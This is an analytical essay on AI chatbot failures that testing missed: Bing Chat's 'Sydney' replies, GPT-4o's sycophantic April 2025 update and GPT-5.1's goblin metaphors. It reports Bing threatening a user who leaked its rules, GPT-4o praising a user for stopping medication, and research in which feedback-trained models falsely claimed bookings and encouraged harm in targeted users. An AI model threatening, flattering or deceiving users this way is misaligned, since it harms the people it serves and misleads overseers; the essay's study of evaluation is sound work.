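A language model starts afresh with each message and works from whatever text the software gives it. According to Microsoft, Bing's model received the user's new message, the recent conversation history, the system prompt, and the top search results.

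The model took all of this as input and generated a reply by repeatedly predicting what text was likely to come next. The software then added the reply to the history, so when the user wrote back, the next input was longer and included the model's own previous answer. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and a new session started with an empty history.

At the beginning of a session, nearly everything the model reads is in the style of a search assistant. After 20 exchanges, much of what it reads may be the conversation itself. Models learn from their training text that a passage usually continues in the style it began in, so an angry paragraph makes another angry paragraph more likely. The first odd reply may happen by chance or in response to something the user wrote. Once that reply is in the history, it makes another odd reply more likely.

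A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile after a friendly reply, but a 90 percent chance of staying hostile after a hostile one. The chance of a hostile reply is 1 percent for the first reply, 4 percent for the fifth, and 7.5 percent for the fifteenth, and it eventually levels off at about 9 percent. A team that tested only opening messages would underestimate the hostility in long conversations by a factor of about nine.

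Something similar happened in Roose's conversation, in which Bing replied 61 times. The 41st reply ends with three questions, asking whether Roose believes Bing, trusts it and likes it. The same three questions end 15 of the remaining 20 replies, including 13 in a row. Roose broke the run by asking for help with buying a rake. Bing searched the web and gave several paragraphs of sensible advice in the style of a shopping guide. Two replies later, it was talking about love and asking the three questions again.

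The transcript leads up to Bing's first declaration of love, though Roose wrote that it came "out of nowhere". Bing had asked whether he liked it, and he said he did. It replied with a string of compliments and offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for one it had never told anyone. After that exchange, a confession of love was one of the more predictable replies from a model trained on human writing.

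### Microsoft's two explanations

Microsoft's post about the first week gave two reasons for the bad replies. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which questions it was answering. The model also sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn’t intend". Microsoft presented both reasons as beliefs, and they were probably quick guesses by well-informed people. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why Bing had professed its love.

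The dependence on conversation history is established, since Microsoft describes it as part of the design. Confusion about the question is less evident in the best-known example. When Roose asked Bing which programming languages it knew, it understood the question well enough to list several, and then complained that it did not know the language of love.

The threshold of 15 questions also seems too simple. In its sixteenth reply to Roose, Bing wrote that it wanted to be alive. That fits the threshold, but Roose had just asked it to imagine its hidden desires and be as unfiltered as possible, which explains the reply at least as well as the conversation's length does. O'Brien found that Bing became defensive after only a handful of questions about its mistakes.

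Von Hagen's experience is a clearer exception. He asked Bing what it knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Bing searched the web for his name and found that he had published its instructions. It called him a potential threat and said its rules mattered more. Willison reproduces the reply, which opens with "Hello, this is Bing". The leaked instructions reserved that greeting for the start of a conversation, so this was almost certainly Bing's first reply rather than the product of a long session.

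Mirroring helps explain the reply to von Hagen, whose question had already presented the rules and his safety as conflicting. It explains the *Avatar* conversation less well, because the user stayed fairly polite and Bing Chat answered their claim that they had meant well all along with a list of accusations.

The explanation is more plausible if the model also mirrored its own earlier replies. Roose typed a line or two at a time, while Bing often answered in several paragraphs, so Bing had written most of the conversation history. By the second hour, his attempts to change the subject made up a small part of the model's input. This follows from how the system worked, but nobody has published a test of it on Bing. Microsoft could have run one by replacing Bing's emotional replies with plain ones in a conversation that went wrong, then having the model answer the last message again. A calm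 answer would mean that Bing's own words had been sustaining the emotional tone.

### Explanations from outside Microsoft

Several writers pointed to the model's training text. Daily Maverick (2023) called training chatbots on a significant fraction of the internet a fundamental problem. Roose wondered whether Bing was drawing on novels in which an AI seduces a human, and Willison thought it had absorbed too much bad science fiction. Something like this must be true, because the model's phrases had to come from somewhere. But it can't explain why Bing behaved worse than ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier and presumably trained on much the same text. O'Brien noted that ChatGPT was far less likely to insult people.

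Willison therefore suspected a difference in post-training. OpenAI had refined ChatGPT by having people compare its responses and training it to prefer the better ones. Because the leaked system prompt contained a long list of rules, Willison wondered whether Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written instructions. He also noticed that one of those instructions was to make responses "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed ChatGPT's protections.

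Both men were guessing, as Willison made clear. Neither had seen a record of how OpenAI and Microsoft trained Bing's model, and outsiders were not sure which model it was. O'Brien's article described the technology as GPT-3.5, and Microsoft later identified it as GPT-4. Narayanan assumed that Bing started with ChatGPT's protections and lost them, but a newer model might never have had them.

Web search is the best documented of the outside explanations. Microsoft confirms that search results went into the model's input, and von Hagen's exchange shows the searches for his name. Kris Yotam's wiki describes a Reddit user who found on February 13 that Bing became very hostile when asked to look up articles about Liu's prompt injection. Ars Technica then independently confirmed the behavior.

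In that situation, the model's input contained a system prompt that described its rules as confidential, a news article about someone who had tricked it into revealing them, and a question about the article. An indignant reply is a natural continuation of that text. Search also gave Bing a kind of memory that Microsoft had not designed. The chatbot kept nothing from one session to the next, but it could find conversations that users had published and articles that journalists had written about them. Search is known to have supplied Bing with reports about itself, but it is less certain whether those reports caused the hostility or only triggered hostility the chatbot was already prone to.

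### Shorter conversations as a remedy

On February 17, Microsoft limited Bing to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in its next post on *The new Bing & Edge*. It counted a question and its reply as one turn, so a session could contain only ten messages. After that, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the history. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

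Clearing the history is a sensible response to drift because it removes the text that keeps a bad tone going. With the invented figures above, about 8 percent of replies in 60-exchange conversations would be hostile, and capping conversations at five exchanges would bring that below 3 percent. But a cap has no effect on the first reply, so it would not have prevented the threat to von Hagen. The cap also took away long conversations, which people evidently liked, and users complained on social media.

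Microsoft began to relax the cap within days. It first allowed 6 exchanges per session and 60 per day, according to a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The limits rose to 10 and 120 on March 8, according to Digital Trends, and to 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). By June 2, they were 30 and 300.

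Thirty exchanges is twice the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble started. The company attributed the increases to its engineers' progress but did not publish details. If the improvement was real, long conversations had exposed a weakness that Microsoft could reduce without keeping conversations short.

Similar replies did return. In February 2024, the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, apologized to a user for accidentally using an emoji, did the same thing three more times, and then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Davalos and Bass (2024), who reported the exchange, compared it to the Sydney episode. Microsoft blamed deliberate attempts to get around its safety filters. The repeated emoji are a small example of the same kind of pattern, in which the chatbot makes a mistake and then keeps repeating it.

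### What users did that was new

Long conversations were a small but not negligible share of Bing's use. A Microsoft spokesperson told Prakash that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, 2023). According to the company's post on the cap, about 1 percent had 50 or more. At those rates, a million conversations would include about 100,000 with at least 15 messages and 10,000 with at least 50. Testers could have created long conversations themselves by taking the time to keep chatting.

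Microsoft's post about the first week also said that some people were using Bing for "social entertainment", which the company "didn’t fully envision". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president at Microsoft, said in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) that the company had not expected conversations that lasted for hours and became personal.

This oversight is hard to excuse because Microsoft had released XiaoIce nine years earlier, and millions of people had turned to that chatbot for company. Microsoft had also instructed Bing to be entertaining. The most likely reason is that Microsoft thought of Bing as a search engine and planned its tests around searches. Users saw a text box that answered in the first person, with emoji, so some began to chat.

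Bing's hidden name, Sydney, made outsiders curious and gave them something to chat about. Anyone testing Bing inside Microsoft could already know the name, so they had little reason to coax it out of the chatbot or ask how it felt about its rules. Red teams could easily have imitated outsiders' curiosity, since trying to extract a chatbot's instructions is an obvious attack, but they would also have had to keep talking afterwards and ask Bing about what it had revealed.

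Of the four novelties, news coverage was the hardest to create in advance, and Microsoft has the best excuse for not testing it. Before February 7, there were no articles about Bing's leaked rules or errors for it to find. Microsoft could have written a few imitation articles and placed them among the search results, but few people in 2022 had experience with a chatbot that read about itself, so thinking of this test would have taken some imagination.

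### The complaint of November 2022

A user complained about very similar behavior on Microsoft's own support forum on November 23, 2022, more than two months before the launch. Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at Nomic, found the thread after the launch and wrote about it on Mastodon. Marcus brought it to a wider audience in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* Willison (2023), in a note named after the thread, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points out that the user posted it a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

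The user, Deepa Gupta, was in India, where Microsoft was trying out a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When asked how to give feedback on its performance, it called itself "perfect and superior". These replies closely resemble those of February 2023, including their short, repetitive sentences and the claim that the user is deluded.

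Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot, threatened to expose it, and became more aggressive as the conversation went on. That would fit Microsoft's later explanation about tone, though it is also ordinary behavior for an annoyed customer.

*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a Microsoft customer service representative who replied on the forum that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Marcus found another post in the thread from December 5.

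When journalists asked about the thread in February, a spokesperson said that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which Microsoft had been testing in India since late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, had tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

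That is difficult to reconcile with The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), which says the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November. If so, some of Microsoft's engineers knew about the problem while Parakhin did not. The report does not name the engineers or say how they found out.

Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies in the complaint were authentic, Mollman writes, though Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The forum has since gone offline, but Willison links to an archived copy. It is unclear which model Gupta was using. Microsoft's phrase "earlier models" suggests an older one, but according to Kris Yotam's wiki, which cites The Wall Street Journal, Microsoft was by then testing an early version of GPT-4 in India. If the wiki is right,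 the complaint concerned a close relative of the model that Microsoft released in February. If the spokesperson was also referring to November, the fault appeared in two different models, possibly because of something they shared, such as the instructions.

Still, the thread is good evidence that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney was abusing a user in November, and that the complaint reached Microsoft's website. It does not show how often this happened or that anybody responsible for the launch read the post. Matsakis forgave executives for missing a few forum messages, but thought they should have known that chatbots misbehave when users provoke them. The failure she describes is partly one of routing, since the representative had no way to recognize that a strange complaint about "Sidney" should go to the people preparing Bing's biggest release in years.

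### Whether a laboratory could have found it

Microsoft's executives argued that this kind of behavior was hard to find without the public. Scott made the strongest claim, telling Roose in an interview on February 15, the day after Roose's conversation with Bing, that "these are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab." In its blog post, the company made the weaker claim that it could not develop a product like this "solely in the lab". Mehdi said that a company could find only so much in the lab, and added that the bad conversations were a handful among about a million "tester previews".

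The careful version is reasonable. Microsoft could not have predicted every subject that people in 169 countries would raise, and some of what Bing said depended on events after the launch. Mehdi's "handful" is less reassuring because it counts only the conversations that became public. Most people who get a strange reply from a search engine don't publicize it, and Microsoft has not published the share of long conversations that went wrong.

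Scott's version is too strong. Roose got his results alone in one evening, without inside knowledge or technical tricks. Five testers, each spending a 40-hour week on long, personal conversations with Bing, could hold 100 two-hour conversations. If only one in 20 such conversations went badly, the testers would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one. They would need instructions to talk to Bing about itself, argue with it when it was mistaken, and continue after it became unpleasant.

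Gupta's complaint came from a member of the public using a trial version, so it supports the view that real users find things that employees overlook. But once the complaint was on the forum, testers no longer had to imagine the situation that exposed the fault. In December 2022, a tester could have typed Gupta's messages into the new Bing, comparing it to Sophia and threatening to report it, and found out within an hour whether it still answered with abuse.

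## Behavior that no test measured: GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5.1's goblins

Flattery is harder for a tester to recognize as a fault than Bing Chat's insults were, because a compliment in a single answer looks like good manners. Compliments become a problem when they are undeserved or appear in every answer, and an automated test won't detect either case unless someone has designed it to.

In 2025, OpenAI released two models with habits that its tests had not measured. In April, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT praise bad ideas and encourage rash decisions. In November, GPT-5.1 began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often in its metaphors. Researchers had been measuring flattery for years, but no one had tracked how often models mentioned goblins. Both habits appeared in ordinary use.

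### The update and its rollback

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The one that made the model flatter users was rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and gave few details in its release notes.

Users soon began posting ChatGPT's replies online. According to CNN (2025), one user had valued a toaster above some cows and cats, and ChatGPT answered that this was not wrong, "just revealing". Another said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you." *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether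 a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

After a stopgap change to the system prompt on Sunday night, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior".

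That was true only by comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Other evidence suggests that the problem began before April 24. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes complaints about ChatGPT's growing flattery that built up over about ten days and then rose steeply after the update. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. HH made an existing tendency much more obvious, and OpenAI had several weeks of public use before then in which to notice it.

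### How separate improvements combined

OpenAI prepares an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining the successful ones in a single model. The candidates for the April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such a signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what the primary signal measured. The Times gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

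Several changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plain answer normally scores 0.30 points more than a flattering one, and three proposed changes favor the flattering answer by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points. If engineers test each change alone, the plain answer still wins by at least 0.18 points, and all three changes pass. When the engineers combine them, the flattering answer gains 0.33 points and wins by 0.03. Real changes interact in more complicated ways, but testers still have to check the combined model for the fault, even if no single change produced it.

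The role of memory is less clear. OpenAI saw that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. An effect would not be surprising, because a model that can read notes about a user's hopes and opinions has more to agree with. Testers who used accounts with no stored memories would have missed any such effect.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It could have tested the explanation by training versions of GPT-4o that each left out one of the changes, much as xAI said it had removed Grok's instructions one at a time to find the harmful ones. OpenAI has not published such an experiment, so how much each change contributed to the flattery remains unknown.

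### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested the model's behavior, but none tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process. Its safety evaluations were mostly about malicious users, rather than people who meant no harm and asked for nothing forbidden, such as someone announcing that they had stopped taking medication.

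According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a version called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

The accounts differ on what the expert testers reported. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The Times reports that a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

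Both accounts could be accurate if the team used the word "sycophancy" among themselves but described the problem more vaguely to the people who approved the launch. If those people did hear the word, their decision is harder to defend, because OpenAI had already instructed its models to avoid sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on it.

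OpenAI described the decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers. But a company that canceled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a day or two to find out what was bothering the testers. If they said the model praised people too much, someone could have shown it a hundred bad ideas and counted how many it praised.

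### Why approval favors flattery

Flattery can improve every measure that OpenAI used in its A/B tests, from thumbs-up ratings to patterns of use. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, considered them less biased, and were more willing to use them again.

The same preference appears in the data that developers use for training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had chosen the better one. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. The model was right for about 71 percent of the pairs it had not seen. Agreement with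 the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors that people would prefer an answer.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers. But training applies the same small preference to many answers, so a model can gradually learn a habit that few raters would have asked for.

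Sharma and colleagues also studied a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and whose scores serve as rewards during training. They tested the one used for Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95 percent of the time. It did better when the correction included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time.

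For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both training and the A/B test. If a model learns in training that praise earns a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up will record its flattery as an improvement. Adding users to the test doesn't help, because someone told that quitting medication is admirable may also give a thumbs-up. Any harm comes later, possibly after the test has ended. OpenAI conceded in its first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

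Choosing among several candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose five versions of a model are equally accurate and differ only in how much they flatter users. If flattery raises approval, the most flattering version will probably win the A/B test, even though nobody set out to make a flattering model. HH passed a comparison of this kind.

Users liked HH in the A/B test but ridiculed it a few days later. In the test, OpenAI averaged the reactions of people who saw only their own conversations. After the release, users could compare screenshots and see ChatGPT praising everyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so most people may have gone on liking HH until it disappeared. OpenAI has not published the ratings from either period.

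### Flattery tests before April 2025

OpenAI could have drawn on an existing test for sycophancy, which Anthropic developed in 2022. In that test, the user states a view and then asks a question, and the tester counts how often the model picks the answer that matches the view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that a language model generated the questions and that larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often. *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* describes running one of these tests on OpenAI's models and reports that the base models, which have not gone through post-training, did not show the same tendency.

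Sharma and colleagues published four further tests in 2023, along with the code and data:

- In the feedback test, the user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a mathematics problem, sometimes adding that they wrote it, like it or dislike it. The tester checks whether the comments become more positive or more negative.
- In the "Are you sure?" test, the user asks a factual question and then doubts the answer. The tester counts how often the model abandons a correct answer.
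- In the answer test, the user suggests an answer while admitting to being unsure. The tester measures how much a wrong suggestion lowers the model's accuracy.
- In the mimicry test, the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet. The tester counts how often the model repeats the mistake without correcting it, although it can name the right poet when asked.

All five assistants tested, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed sycophancy. When users doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent, the most for Meta's Llama 2 and the least for GPT-4.

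OpenAI could have run all of these tests on HH before releasing it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler argues that OpenAI definitely should have tested for sycophancy. He also asks what the tests would have shown, which is uncertain because the published tests measured something slightly different from what went wrong in April.

The feedback test seems closest to the soggy cereal cafe example, but it measures how much the model's comments change when the user claims to like or dislike the work. Suppose an older model calls a mediocre poem "promising" when a stranger wrote it and "wonderful" when the user did, while a newer model calls every poem a masterpiece. The newer model gets the better score because its verdict never changes, even though it flatters everyone.

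Other tests measured whether a model would give up a correct answer under pressure, but a model could do well on them and still congratulate someone for stopping their medication. In SycEval, published in early 2025, a model answers questions about mathematics and medicine and then faces increasingly elaborate rebuttals. *PARROT* (2025) reports that SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58 percent, but most of the changed answers went from wrong to right, which a user would usually welcome.

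An experiment published five months before the update gives another reason to doubt that the existing tests would have been enough. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when the simulated user wanted encouragement. In a booking task, it learned to claim it had made a reservation when the booking had failed.

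The researchers then reduced the share of simulated users who would reward harmful encouragement to 2 percent. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This training did not change its scores on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. Even when every user rewarded bad behavior, the scores often hardly changed. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm.

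The experiment was limited because it used simulated users designed to reward bad answers and a model far smaller than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's flattery was also less selective, which should have made it easier to detect. Still, the experiment used the same kind of reward that OpenAI added in April, and it showed that a clean result on a general sycophancy test could be misleading.

OpenAI could have written a better test in a few hours. A tester could collect 200 bad plans and worrying announcements, such as a hopeless business idea or a decision to stop taking medication, and give them to the old and new versions of GPT-4o. If the old version endorsed 40 of them and the new one endorsed 90, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance. Testers could have anticipated such prompts, since people had been telling chatbots about their plans for years.

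Even this test needs a fixed standard as well as a comparison with the previous version. GG was already too flattering, so HH might have looked only slightly worse by comparison. A developer that compares each update only with the previous one can approve a long series of small increases in flattery.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests and sped up that work after the rollback. The company promised to make the tests part of its release process and to let behavioral problems block a launch.

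### Flattery tests since the rollback

Outsiders built their own test within a few days. On April 30, Thacker (2025), in *Introducing the Glazing Score*, presented prompts he and a friend had designed after seeing examples of ChatGPT's flattery. "Glazing" is slang for excessive praise. The prompts cover subjects such as pseudoscience, paranoia and moral panics, often without asking for approval directly. One asks whether tone of voice matters when people talk to their plants, and a model does well if it gently questions the assumption that talking helps. This prompt tests whether a model accepts a doubtful premise, which is only part of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

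In May, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) published a more thorough test in *Social Sycophancy*. They argued that earlier researchers had focused on beliefs that could be checked against a correct answer. People who ask for personal advice often don't state their beliefs, and their questions may have no single right answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore defined social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. Their test, ELEPHANT, looks for five behaviors: comforting people without criticizing them, approving of bad conduct, hedging, suggesting only ways to cope, and accepting a mistaken premise.

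Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. The models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of their answers, compared with 22 percent of people's answers. They accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 percent of their answers, compared with 60 percent of people's. The researchers also used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models said the writer was not at fault 42 percent of the time on average.

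These figures give developers a fixed standard, which a comparison between two versions lacks. The standard is imperfect because strangers on the internet can be harsher than a good adviser, and Cheng and colleagues did not treat the human answers as correct. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, although its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83 percent of the time. GPT-4o was also one of the eight models tested, but the study does not identify the version, so its results are not a measurement of HH.

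ELEPHANT also includes pairs of Reddit posts about the same conflict. One is by a writer the forum judged to be in the right, and the other gives the opposing person's point of view. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably flattering one of them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 such pairs. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ordinary users tried similar tests. They pretended to be a second person when talking to ChatGPT, or gave the same prompt to other chatbots to see whether they would be more critical.

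Developers now have many sycophancy tests, but the tests often disagree. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the eight models on ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic on SycEval. *Syco-bench* measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend, copies the user's position, prefers ideas that it thinks are the user's and plays along with delusions. Scores on these four parts are only weakly correlated (below 0.3), according to *PARROT*. A model that disagrees with a user in an argument may still praise the user's bad poem, so a developer needs several tests to support a claim that a model doesn't flatter people.

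Small details of the test also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user asked a question instead of making an assertion. It also describes a concern that researchers usually let another model do the scoring without checking whether people would agree with its scores.

Test results also depend on how researchers reach the model. Most automated tests use an API, which lets a program send messages to a model directly, while the public uses an app or a website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API with the chat interface in 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each 20 turns long. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations, and the results differed greatly between the two routes. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and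 reinforced fewer delusions. The sample is small, but the findings are a good reason to repeat at least some tests in the product that people will use.

There are signs that the problem can be contained. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared older and newer models on two measures and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy. Models that were instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher than all the others, so the measures can at least detect a large increase. An increase as obvious as the one in April 2025 should be easier to catch now if the developer runs the tests on the finished product and acts on the results.

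### Goblins in ChatGPT

No published test could have helped OpenAI detect the next habit it had not measured, GPT-5.1's increased use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the search. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

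A rise of 175 percent means that the word had become 2.75 times as common. A rare word can still be rare after such a rise, and a single mention of a goblin in an answer may be charming. OpenAI did not consider the numbers especially alarming and did not find the cause at that time.

The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and both employees and users noticed. OpenAI then compared groups of users and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among those who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt telling the model to be playful and to undercut pretension with humor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, an average rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

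The system prompt explained some of this, since a model that tries to be playful will use more fanciful language. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was strengthening it. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not.

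A reward signal that OpenAI had created to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. It did so in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. That figure shows how often the signal favored these answers, but not by how much. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness, and the model learned to use creature metaphors because they reliably earned the reward.

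### How the habit spread

A third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 200 to 600 in every 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 2 to 6 in every 10,000 others.

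The goblin habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality partly because the same weights produce every personality. Training the model to mention goblins more often after the Nerdy system prompt changes weights that it also uses after every other prompt. The model may learn to limit the habit to the Nerdy prompt, but the reward doesn't require this, because answers without that prompt receive neither a bonus nor a penalty for mentioning goblins.

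Mentions of goblins also spread because OpenAI trains new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. After the reward made goblins more common, some ended up in the examples that later models learned to imitate, and those models then mentioned goblins even more often. OpenAI found many goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also checked mentions of frogs, but most were relevant to the conversation.

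GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without the prompt. It is less clear whether the reward or the imitated examples were responsible. Both may have contributed, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause.

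Other researchers have produced similar leaks on purpose. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes training models to show a trait, such as recklessness, in the presence of a special word and then measuring how much of it appears without the word. Some of the trait leaked, and on a set of programming tasks, models trained with one word leaked about three times as much as models trained with another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues also found that the harmful habits their model learned in one setting often carried over to other settings. A developer can't assume that a reward meant for one personality or group of users will affect only that personality or group, so it has to test the model outside the setting in which it gave the reward.

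OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. Testing caught the habit this time mainly because the employees already knew about it. OpenAI then added an instruction to avoid goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that users later found the instruction in a file the company had published on GitHub.

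### Whether testers could have looked for goblins

Before November 2025, no one could reasonably have expected OpenAI to test how often a model mentioned goblins. Researchers had been warning about flattery since 2021, and the Model Spec discourages it, but no document discouraged mentioning goblins, and testers could not have listed every word that a model might overuse.

A program could have compared the vocabulary of the old and new models without being told which word to look for. Suppose "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 10,000 answers from the old model and 2.75 of every 10,000 from the new one. In 100,000 answers from each, the word would appear in about 10 of the old model's answers and 27 or 28 of the new model's. Across tens of thousands of words, a few differences of that size would occur by chance. With a million answers from each model, the counts would be about 100 and 275, a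 difference very unlikely to occur by chance.

Even then, "goblin" would have been only one entry on a long list, because a new model's vocabulary changes for many harmless reasons. Someone would have had to read the list and decide this word was worth investigating. Testers would have had a better chance of noticing the increase if they had run the same prompts with each personality switched on. Nerdy answers contained far more goblins than the rest, but only one answer in 40 was Nerdy in a random sample of conversations.

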